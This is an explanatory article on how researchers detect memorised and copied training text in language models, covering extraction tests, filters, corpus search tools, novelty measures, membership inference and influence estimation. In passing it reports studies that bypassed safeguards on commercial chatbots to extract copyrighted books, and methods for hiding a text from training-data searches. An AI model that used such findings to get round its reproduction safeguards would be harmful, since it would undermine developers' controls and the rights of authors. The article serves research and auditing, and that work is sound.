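Some memorised text is almost impossible to obtain by sampling from the model. In the 2026 comparison with unseen text, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability above a certain threshold was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage from a book. The threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, someone who sampled a billion continuations a second would wait about 3,000 years for it on average. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can therefore detect memorisation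 that would almost never show up in its output.

Companies that sell access to a model usually don't release its parameters, and they add safeguards against regurgitation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. In the most successful runs, they recovered these shares of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word:

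| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. All four models have since been superseded, and the results don't show how much their successors would reproduce.

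### Ordinary use

Extraction tests are adversarial, in that the tester tries to get training data out of a model, for example by pasting in half a page of *Beloved* and asking for the rest. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users aren't trying to do this. They gave chatbots 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial, and searched the responses for runs of at least 50 characters that also appeared in 10 terabytes of web text.

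On average, such runs made up 7 to 15 per cent of the output, depending on the model. Explanatory texts had at least three times as much overlap as creative ones, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27 per cent. In a 600-word essay of about 3,600 characters, 10 per cent would be 360 characters, or seven fragments of eight or nine words each. A plagiarism checker might miss all seven. With the settings Schleimer and colleagues used on web pages, winnowing guarantees a match only for runs of 149 characters or more.

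Many of the fragments were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others occurred on only a few web pages. Long fragments were rare. About 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a fragment of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained a fragment of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

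Aerni and colleagues used two comparisons to tell memorisation from coincidence. They asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after the end of each model's training. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so stock phrases can't explain all of it. They also collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online too recently to be in the training data. At least half of the human texts of each kind contained no 50-character match.

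The human film reviews nevertheless had a high average overlap with web text, over 7 per cent, because some reviewers had copied. The researchers checked 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80 per cent. Of these, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copied from other sites.

The companies had not disclosed what they trained these models on, so the web text was only a stand-in. It ended in March 2022 and will have missed some newer and private sources. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem by testing three models with public training corpora and searching them in full for matches. They counted matching runs of at least 50 tokens, because in the Wikipedia comparison OLMo 2 32B had reproduced only 0.02 per cent of endings of that length that were not in its training data, compared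 with 0.74 per cent of those that were.

| What the model received | Outputs with a run of 50 or more tokens from the training corpus |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and corpus. Most of the long runs that appeared without a prompt were licences, code, templates and formulaic newspaper notices, which the corpora contain many times. The results may not apply to chatbots, because these models had not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

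Even when Barmina and colleagues gave the model the start of a training document, it continued with that document's text in only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of cases. Most of the long matches in its output came from other documents, so a checker who compared the output only with the document behind the prompt would have missed them.

### What filters and training changes leave behind

Some providers block output that matches existing text, as GitHub does with Copilot. Aerni and colleagues noticed that Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "RECITATION" and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped in mid-sentence. Such filters can stop long exact copies. But when Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built one that blocked every exact match with the training data, memorised information still got through (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

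Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that counted as extractable from Llama 2 70B only when near-copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text at all under the chosen settings, so a filter for exact matches would never have blocked its output. One near-copy differed from the original by a single space after a dash, and the model produced it with a probability of 78 per cent.

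A filter can't list every near-copy in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion versions. The filter could instead block anything sufficiently similar to a known passage, but its designers would have to choose a threshold, as they would for a plagiarism checker, and it would block some original text.

Filters can also make copying harder to detect. If a filter blocks exact copies but lets near-copies through, the copies that reach the teacher are the ones her software is least likely to recognise, so the text may look more original than it is.

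Telling a model not to reproduce existing text reduces copying on average. When Aerni and colleagues added such an instruction, the overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16 to about 6 per cent, but the models still occasionally reproduced runs of 600 to 700 characters.

Developers can also remove repeated texts from the corpus before training. This step, called deduplication, should reduce memorisation because repetition increases it, but it doesn't prevent all memorisation. When Comma, one of the models in Barmina and colleagues' study, was given no prompt, 6.6 per cent of its outputs contained a long run of text that occurred exactly once in its corpus. Removing duplicate documents also leaves repeated copies of a famous speech in the corpus if many different articles and books quote it.

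Later training also has a limited effect. Another developer continued Comma's training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text and one-third original data. Barmina and colleagues gave both models the same prefixes from the original corpus, and the share of outputs containing a long run of text from that corpus was 13.6 per cent for Comma and 11.4 per cent for the later model. Training a model to refuse requests for memorized text doesn't necessarily remove the text from the model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that further training can make commercial models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books despite their safeguards.

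### Why asking the author does not settle it

If a student asks a language model where a sentence in her essay came from, the answer is only another prediction. In Aerni and colleagues' study, models sometimes reproduced a quotation correctly but attributed it to the wrong speaker or to no one. An answer that the sentence is the model's own is no better evidence of its source than a wrong attribution.

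A reproduced passage often can't be traced to a single source. In one of the corpora that Barmina and colleagues searched, the opening of a long reproduced passage typically occurred between 10 and 149 times, depending on the model and prompt. Any of those copies, or all of them together, could have shaped the model's parameters.

People also copy without realising it, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In *Cryptomnesia*, Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four people take turns naming examples of a category. The researchers then asked each person to recall their own examples and add others that nobody had mentioned. Depending on the task, about 3 to 9 per cent of answers repeated someone else's, although participants had been told to avoid this. They most often repeated the person who had spoken just before them.

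These rates aren't comparable with those for language models, because the participants repeated single words rather than passages. But the experiment shows that a person can sincerely claim someone else's idea as their own. Brown and Murphy could count such cases because they had a record of everything the group had said.

Richard Owen, a federal judge in New York, had no such record when he ruled on George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" in 1976. The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons, had sued Harrison for copyright infringement. Both songs repeat the same two short motifs in almost the same pattern, and both have the same grace note in the same place in one version of the second motif. Owen did not believe that Harrison had copied the song deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had known "He's So Fine" and reproduced it subconsciously, and that this was still infringement.

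Owen could reach that conclusion without relying on Harrison's memory, because the plaintiff had named the earlier song and Owen could compare it with Harrison's. The student's teacher has no named source to compare with the model's sentence. The model's developer, however, normally has a copy of the training texts, whereas nobody had a record of the songs Harrison had heard.

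## Searching a model's entire training set

Anyone can search a model's training texts if its developer publishes them, but few developers do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and the data behind Pythia, SmolLM, SmolLM2 and Comma are also public. None of these is among the strongest models. Most open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, come without their training data, as do commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Their developers could search the data privately, but outsiders could not check the results.

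If the student got her essay from an OLMo model, her teacher can compare it with the model's entire training set. The search may still fail to recognise a copy.

### A sorted list of every ending

The training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to read through for each query. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that solves this problem with a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. If each word counts as one token, "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

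| Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

The suffix array is the left column: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. The index doesn't need to store the right column, because the program can read the words from the text itself.

Sorting the suffixes puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The last two suffixes begin with "the", so the word occurs twice, at positions 1 and 5. "The dog" would belong between those two suffixes, and neither begins with it, so the phrase isn't in the text.

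To find the right place, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of 4.6 trillion suffixes takes about 42 such steps, and doubling the corpus adds only one. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position, or about 10 terabytes for this corpus. A table of only the 5-grams would take 28 terabytes.

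### From an answer to the documents behind it

OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 offers alongside its models, uses infini-gram to show where parts of a response occur in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest matches. From each position in the response, the program looks up the rest of the response in the suffix array. If the response is "the cat sat on the rug" and the corpus is the sentence above, the response belongs between the last two rows. It shares its first five words with one row and its first word with the other, so the longest match is "the cat sat on the". The program drops any match that lies inside a longer one, such as "cat sat on the". A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
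2. Keep the unusual matches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Rare words and greater length both lower the product.
3. Fetch up to ten excerpts from the training data for each match. If there are more, the program picks ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
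5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response as the query, and colour them by relevance.

In a test on 98 conversations, the responses averaged 458 tokens, and the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

For a response of that length, OLMoTrace keeps 23 matches, even if they are all short. Original text will have highlights too, so a teacher shouldn't read them as a list of copied passages. OLMoTrace also chooses the ten excerpts at random, so the document a phrase first came from may not appear.

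Liu, Blanton and colleagues present the tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned a phrase. They warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the response or as evidence that the response is true. In one of their examples, an OLMo model writes a Tolkien-style story that includes "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool displays hobbit fan fiction containing the same words. The match doesn't show that the model learned the phrase from the fan fiction. Estimating how much a document influenced the response requires other methods.

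OLMoTrace also depends on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports a 2026 test on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because the new names broke long matches into short pieces that many programs share.

### How much of a model's wording is new

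Full-corpus searches can also measure how much of a model's output is new. The usual measure, n-novelty, is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates it with single letters as tokens. If the corpus consists of "hello" and "world", the text "lloyd" contains four pairs of adjacent letters, of which "oy" and "yd" are new, so its 2-novelty is 50 per cent. Both of its runs of four letters are new, so its 4-novelty is 100 per cent.

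McCoy and colleagues made such measurements in 2021 with an analysis called RAVEN. According to Merrill and colleagues, that study used small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Only 2 to 3 per cent of the models' word pairs were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text, but their longer runs of words were new more often than those in human text.

With a larger model, Pythia 12B, and a training set of 334 billion tokens, Merrill and colleagues found the opposite:

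| Length of run | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard code. Pythia copied more when the researchers made it favour its most likely tokens more strongly, and the share of new 10-token runs fell as low as 69 per cent.

The human texts in the table were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the training data was collected. Merrill and colleagues had first tried documents that the data's creators had set aside for testing, but a quarter of these shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. Human writing can look copied because the training set contains a duplicate of it.

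### New wording and creativity

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combine matching runs of different lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length L, they compute the share of a text's words that aren't in any matching run of at least L words, then add up these shares. Suppose a ten-word text has one run of six words that matches the corpus and no other match of at least five words. The share is 0.4 for minimum lengths of five and six, and 1 for a minimum of seven, so these three shares add up to 1.8 out of a possible 3.

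Professional writers and historical figures scored on average 66.2 per cent higher for originality than language models from GPT-3 to Llama 2. Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents, a partial substitute for the models' training data. For older human texts, they first removed documents that copied, quoted or cited those texts, because a famous novel would otherwise match copies of itself.

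New wording is not necessarily good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers gave 8,618 ratings of expressions in passages by humans and language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it novel and thought it made sense both on its own and in context. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds of a creative rating. Yet expressions in the top quarter of n-gram novelty were not judged creative in about 91 per cent of ratings. Creative expressions were rare throughout the study, so that figure alone doesn't show that n-gram novelty is useless, but it would be a poor way to identify them.

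Good writing in common words can also score low on this measure. One writer praised the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which had one of the lowest n-gram novelty scores in the study. In 2025, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* similarly reported that in problem solving and research ideation, texts with original ideas didn't necessarily contain many unique n-grams.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested the Creativity Index on 200 short stories, half of them written by humans. The index's correlation with human ratings of creativity was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Saakyan and colleagues found that the index did help predict which of two passages experts would prefer. But each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model,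 so the index may have succeeded by separating human from machine text.

A student can write a dull essay without copying, so low creativity isn't evidence of copying. The weak link between n-gram novelty and creativity matters more if someone uses n-gram novelty as a reward, because a model can raise its score with odd wording. Saakyan and colleagues found that in the OLMo models' passages, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to make sense in context. They found no such effect in the human passages.

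### Text that a model completes after its removal

A search can fail to find a match for a passage even though the model learned it from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then collected 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word from the first 25, deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch.

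The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages. One was a genealogy website's statement that the family history of the "Newland" last name "is maintained by the AncientFaces community". The site uses the same sentence on its pages for other surnames. Those pages stay in the corpus when the Newland passage is deleted, so the model can learn the wording from them and take the name from the prompt.

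When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share of passages that the retrained models could complete fell to about 1 per cent. The deletion also removed 31 per cent of the training data. Many of the remaining completions continued simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages that the models still completed, and found near-copies of all of them. They saw no sign that a model had arrived at a complex passage independently.

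They also showed that someone can deliberately hide a text from a search. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on the damaged copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters often worked too, because it changes the tokens but leaves the text readable.

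"Not in the training data" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says what counts as a match. If one shared pair of tokens is enough, nearly everything is in the data, since 95 per cent of the pairs in Merrill and colleagues' new human texts already occurred there. If only an exact 50-token match counts, a passage with one changed token is absent. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that any single match length is an adequate definition. They suggest also considering what information about a text went into preparing the data, since making damaged copies of a text requires having it.

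### What a clean search proves

Suppose the student's 600-word essay has 800 tokens. It contains 781 runs of 20 tokens, and a program that takes 20 milliseconds per lookup can search for them all in about 16 seconds. If it finds none, and the index is complete and correct, this proves that the essay shares no run of 20 or more tokens with the training data.

The proof doesn't cover paraphrases or translations. To look for these, a checker can search the whole corpus by meaning. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, did this for SmolLM and SmolLM2, using about 20 terabytes of embeddings and indexes. They divided each output's similarity to its closest match by the typical value for human texts that weren't in the corpus. If an output scores 0.66 and comparable human texts typically score 0.60, the result is 1.1, so the output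 is somewhat closer to the training data than new human writing usually is.

The SmolLM models scored close to 1 when they continued a human text, but their writing was closer to the training data when they wrote without context. Davydov and colleagues also found similarity over longer passages than n-gram studies had reported. A score of 1 doesn't show that the model copied nothing, because human writers also paraphrase. A higher score may reflect a shared subject, and no score can establish whether the model took an idea from a particular document.

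A search of the training data also misses anything the model received later. If the model searched the web while writing the essay, it could have copied a page published that morning. The student could also have pasted her classmate's essay into the prompt and asked for a new version. Neither text would be in the training data, so the search could miss even a word-for-word copy.

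## Inferring what a model was trained on and which documents shaped an output

Suppose the student's essay came from a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data private. Her teacher can't search the data, but statistical methods may reveal something about what it contains. Membership inference tests whether a given document was in a model's training data. Most methods require the document and the probabilities the model assigns to the document's tokens. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given output. It requires the model's parameters and the training documents, so it is mainly useful to developers and to researchers working with open models.

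### Three membership tests

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services could reveal which records were in their training data. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, so membership alone shows that someone was a patient.

For language models, the simplest test uses the loss, which is the average error per token:

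```
loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log P(xₙ | x₁ ... xₙ₋₁)]
```

Training lowers the loss on the training documents, so a low loss suggests that a document was in the training set. But a document full of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. Some tests correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss on the same document, or by dividing the loss by the document's compressed size.

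*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposed another test, Min-K%, which averages the error over only the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar document usually contains a few tokens that the model predicts very badly. Take two sentences of five tokens each, with k set to 20 per cent, so that only the worst token counts:

| | Probabilities of the five tokens | Loss | Min-20% |
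|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.05, 0.6 | 0.91 | 3.00 |
| Second sentence | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.20 |

The loss test can't distinguish the two sentences. Min-K% ranks the second as more likely to be a training text because none of its tokens was badly predicted.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, takes far more work. The tester trains many reference models that resemble the target model, about half of them with the document in their training data and half without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, give the score as

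```
score(x) = p_IN(loss of the target model on x) / p_OUT(loss of the target model on x)
```

Here p_IN is a normal distribution fitted to the losses of the reference models that were trained on the document, and p_OUT is one fitted to the losses of those that weren't. Suppose the teacher suspects that the target model was trained on a magazine article. The reference models trained on it have an average loss of 2.0, the others have an average of 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the score is about 2.7. If she started with a 50 per cent probability that the model was trained on the article, that probability rises to 73 per cent.

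One article among billions normally changes the loss much less than that. If the first average were 2.18 instead of 2.0, the score would be only 1.3 and the probability 57 per cent.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation and uses only reference models trained without the document. It estimates how often such a model would do as well on the document as the target does. In the example, this would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

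### Why the early results looked too good

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that it gives a random training document a higher membership score than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Early results for language models were encouraging. The 2023 paper on Min-K% introduced WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts about events. Texts from before a model's training cutoff count as members of the training data, and later texts count as non-members. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with a model from Meta, and 0.88 on a similar collection of books with GPT-3.

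In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise without the gap in dates. They used Pythia models, which were trained on a public dataset called the Pile, and took the non-members from a part of the Pile that its creators had held back for testing. None of the five tests they tried had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub.

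Replacing the non-members from Wikipedia with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members, raised the AUC of the best test on the largest model from 0.579 to 0.796. The test and the model were unchanged, so most of the apparent success came from telling old articles from new ones.

In the survey *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to identify training documents by counting words, without using the language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on the books, higher than Min-K% had reached with access to the models. On WikiMIA, its most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023".

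The difference can be hard to remove. For an earlier study, Meeus and other researchers chose members and non-members from the online library Project Gutenberg with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. The word counter still separated them almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The books that had gone online later contained fewer old spellings and racist words.

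When Meeus and colleagues used randomly split data, neither the older tests nor five newer ones did noticeably better than guessing. Researchers still use WikiMIA to evaluate new tests. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, uses both WikiMIA and Duan and colleagues' benchmark.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) offers a cleaner way to make such comparisons. Some developers publish copies of a model from different points in its training, along with the training data. Texts that the model processed just before one of these points are members for that copy, and texts it processed just after are non-members. Both come from the same mixture of data, so a word counter should not be able to tell them apart.

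Members and non-members also overlap, even when they are divided at random. Duan and colleagues found that on average 41 per cent of the 7-grams in held-out medical papers, and 77 per cent in held-out GitHub files, also occurred in the training set. A model may therefore have seen most of a document that was never in its training data.

### Thousands of reference models

The weak results could have been the fault of weak tests, since researchers rarely train reference models for something as expensive as a language model. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on subsets of a public collection of web text. They used 128 reference models for each test. In the main experiment, each model went through its training data once, as is common for large models:

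| Parameters of the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 unless the model saw the same texts repeatedly. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. With a much smaller training set, the AUC came close to 1 after 13 passes.

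Even the most confident results were often wrong. Half of the texts that Hayes and colleagues tested were in the training data, but of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not. Results for the same text also varied between target models, depending on the order of the training data.

Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the 713 members from the model. A 90 per cent chance of extracting the easiest one would have required sampling about 230,000 continuations. Membership tests and extraction tests therefore measure different things, and a negative result on one is weak evidence about the other.

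### Why a positive result is not proof

Suppose the magazine's publisher wants to prove in court that the developer trained on the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no test of this kind can do it, however accurate it may be. The publisher would have to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent developer. The false-alarm rate for the article x is

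```
false-alarm rate = P(the test flags x | training without x)
```

To measure the test's false positive rate, the publisher would have to train the same model many times without the article and count how often the test still flags it. Only the developer knows the data and the training procedure, and the retraining would be prohibitively expensive even for the developer.

Running the test instead on articles published after the model's training, which it can't have seen, measures how the test behaves on newer articles, with the problems that Meeus and colleagues found. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they help only publishers whose articles date from those weeks. The developer may also have collected the magazine's website a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data.

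Hayes and colleagues agree that setting a reliable false-alarm rate in practice is an unresolved problem.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also often flag samples that only resemble training data. If an auditor used such a test in court, the developer could point to these errors and argue that the model had learned from something similar. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar samples that the model has memorised but can't reliably determine which of them was in the training data.

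### Canaries and copyright traps

Publishers who plant canaries in their documents before the developer collects the data can later test whether a model was trained on them, with a known false-alarm rate. A canary is a random string, such as a nine-digit number in the hidden code of a web page. If a model was not trained on the page, its loss on that number would be lower than on other nine-digit numbers only by chance.

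After the developer releases the model, the publisher draws 999 other numbers at random and computes the model's loss on all 1,000. If the planted number has the lowest loss, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. In general, if X is the set of strings from which the publisher drew the canary, and the test accuses the developer whenever the canary is among the k lowest losses, then

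```
false-alarm rate ≤ k / |X|
```

Zhang and colleagues prove this in two lines. If training didn't involve the canary, the ranking of the strings doesn't depend on which one the publisher chose, and at most k of the |X| strings can be in the top k. This doesn't require retraining the model. The proof does require the publisher to choose the canary at random, and it fails if other websites repeat the string, though a meaningless number in hidden code is unlikely to spread.

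Copyright traps, proposed by Meeus and colleagues in 2024, apply the same idea to copyrighted works. Zhang and colleagues note that the proposal did not rank the trap against alternatives or put a limit on false alarms. A publisher can also watermark its text by using a secret random seed to favour some words slightly over others, then test whether a model has learned the same preference.

These methods can prove that a developer used a document. A negative result doesn't rule this out, because the developer may have stripped the hidden code or used a copy of the article without it, or the model may have been trained on the canary only once and retained no measurable trace. A canary also can't help with documents that were already online without one.

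### Testing many documents together

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, such as everything the magazine has published, because weak evidence from each document adds up. Suppose being in the training data improves a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing documents one at a time would give an AUC of about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Averaged over 1,000 independent documents, the same difference is more than three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it.

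Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* by combining the scores of many paragraphs. They conclude that it works on language models, but only with multiple documents.

The comparison still needs a second set of documents whose average score would match the collection's if the model had been trained on none of the collection. Maini and colleagues suggested that authors use their own unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from its drafts, and that publishing it changes the rest of the web.

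In one thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every extract of the Harry Potter books from a copy of the web and trains a model on the rest. The model will still give the published text a lower loss than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares the two versions would wrongly indicate that the books were in the training data.

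### Ruling out every possible source

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies how a model's owner might contest a claim that a single record was in the training data. To certify the student's essay as original, however, the teacher would have to rule out every document that could be its source. She can dismiss a false match by comparing the document with the essay, but if her test misses the real source, she may certify a copy.

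In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues tested 16.8 million examples and found that LiRA recognised a member as such 54.3 per cent of the time on average. If ten of the teacher's candidates were in the training data, the chance that a test with this rate recognises all ten is 0.543¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. The table gives the chance of missing at least one, for this test and for two imaginary ones that are far better:

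| Members among the candidates | Test finds 54.3% of members | Test finds 99% | Test finds 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The calculation treats the misses as independent, which they aren't quite, because some texts are harder to recognise than others. But with billions of training documents, the test would still miss many under any realistic dependence. Most of the missed documents will have nothing to do with the essay, but the teacher can't tell which ones do, because the test didn't flag them.

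She could lower the threshold to catch more members. But if the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that catches 99 per cent of members also flags about 94 per cent of non-members, so it would clear hardly any documents.

The tests can also miss a training document if the version tested differs slightly from the one used in training. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in documents from the training set. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of documents outside the training set, the test with a second model flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the edited documents, and the plain loss test flagged none. The out-of-place token raised the loss so much that it was higher for the edited documents than for documents outside the training set. When the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the tokens with words of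 similar meaning, the tests flagged between 2 and 8 per cent. So if the teacher tests the magazine's printed version and the developer used an online version with small changes, the result may be negative.

Full paraphrases also lower the scores. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the shortest texts lowered Min-K%'s average score on them from 62.3 to 58.1.

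The teacher still needs the list of candidates, because testing the essay itself wouldn't show whether the model was trained on it. A language model usually gives high probabilities to text it has just written, so the essay will have a low loss either way.

A verified record of the training data would show whether a document was included, but not whether a model's output is original. A model trained without the Harry Potter books could still retell their plot if its training data included other texts that described it. And even if the record lists a particular magazine article, that article may not have influenced an essay the model wrote.

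### Estimating each document's influence

OLMoTrace looks for training documents that share wording with the essay. Attribution methods instead try to estimate each document's effect on the essay, defined as how much higher the model's loss on the essay would be if the developer had left that document out and trained again.

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate this without retraining. For a training document z and an output y, the formula is

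```
influence(z, y) = ∇loss(y)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇loss(z)
```

The gradient, ∇loss, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how its gradient changes. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the loss on y if z had been missing from the training data.

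A toy model with one parameter shows how influence is calculated. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and training sets the parameter to their average, 3. The loss on a number x is (3 − x)²/2, so its gradient is 3 − x and its second derivative, H, is 1. Suppose the output is 4. The influence of 5 is then (3 − 4) × (3 − 5) = 2. Dividing this by 4, the number of training examples, gives the predicted increase in the loss on the output if 5 were removed, which is 0.5.

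The toy model is small enough to retrain four times, leaving out a different number each time:

| Number left out | Predicted change in the loss on 4 | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 4 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 5 | +0.50 | +0.89 |

The formula puts the numbers in the right order but underestimates the largest effect by almost half, partly because it is accurate only for small changes, and removing one number out of four is a big one. With billions of documents, each removal is tiny, but other errors appear. For example, the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and training of large models usually stops before that.

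The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 billion billion entries. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, treats the trained model as if it were linear near its final parameters. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how gradients compare with one another. It then averages the results over several trained models to reduce noise.

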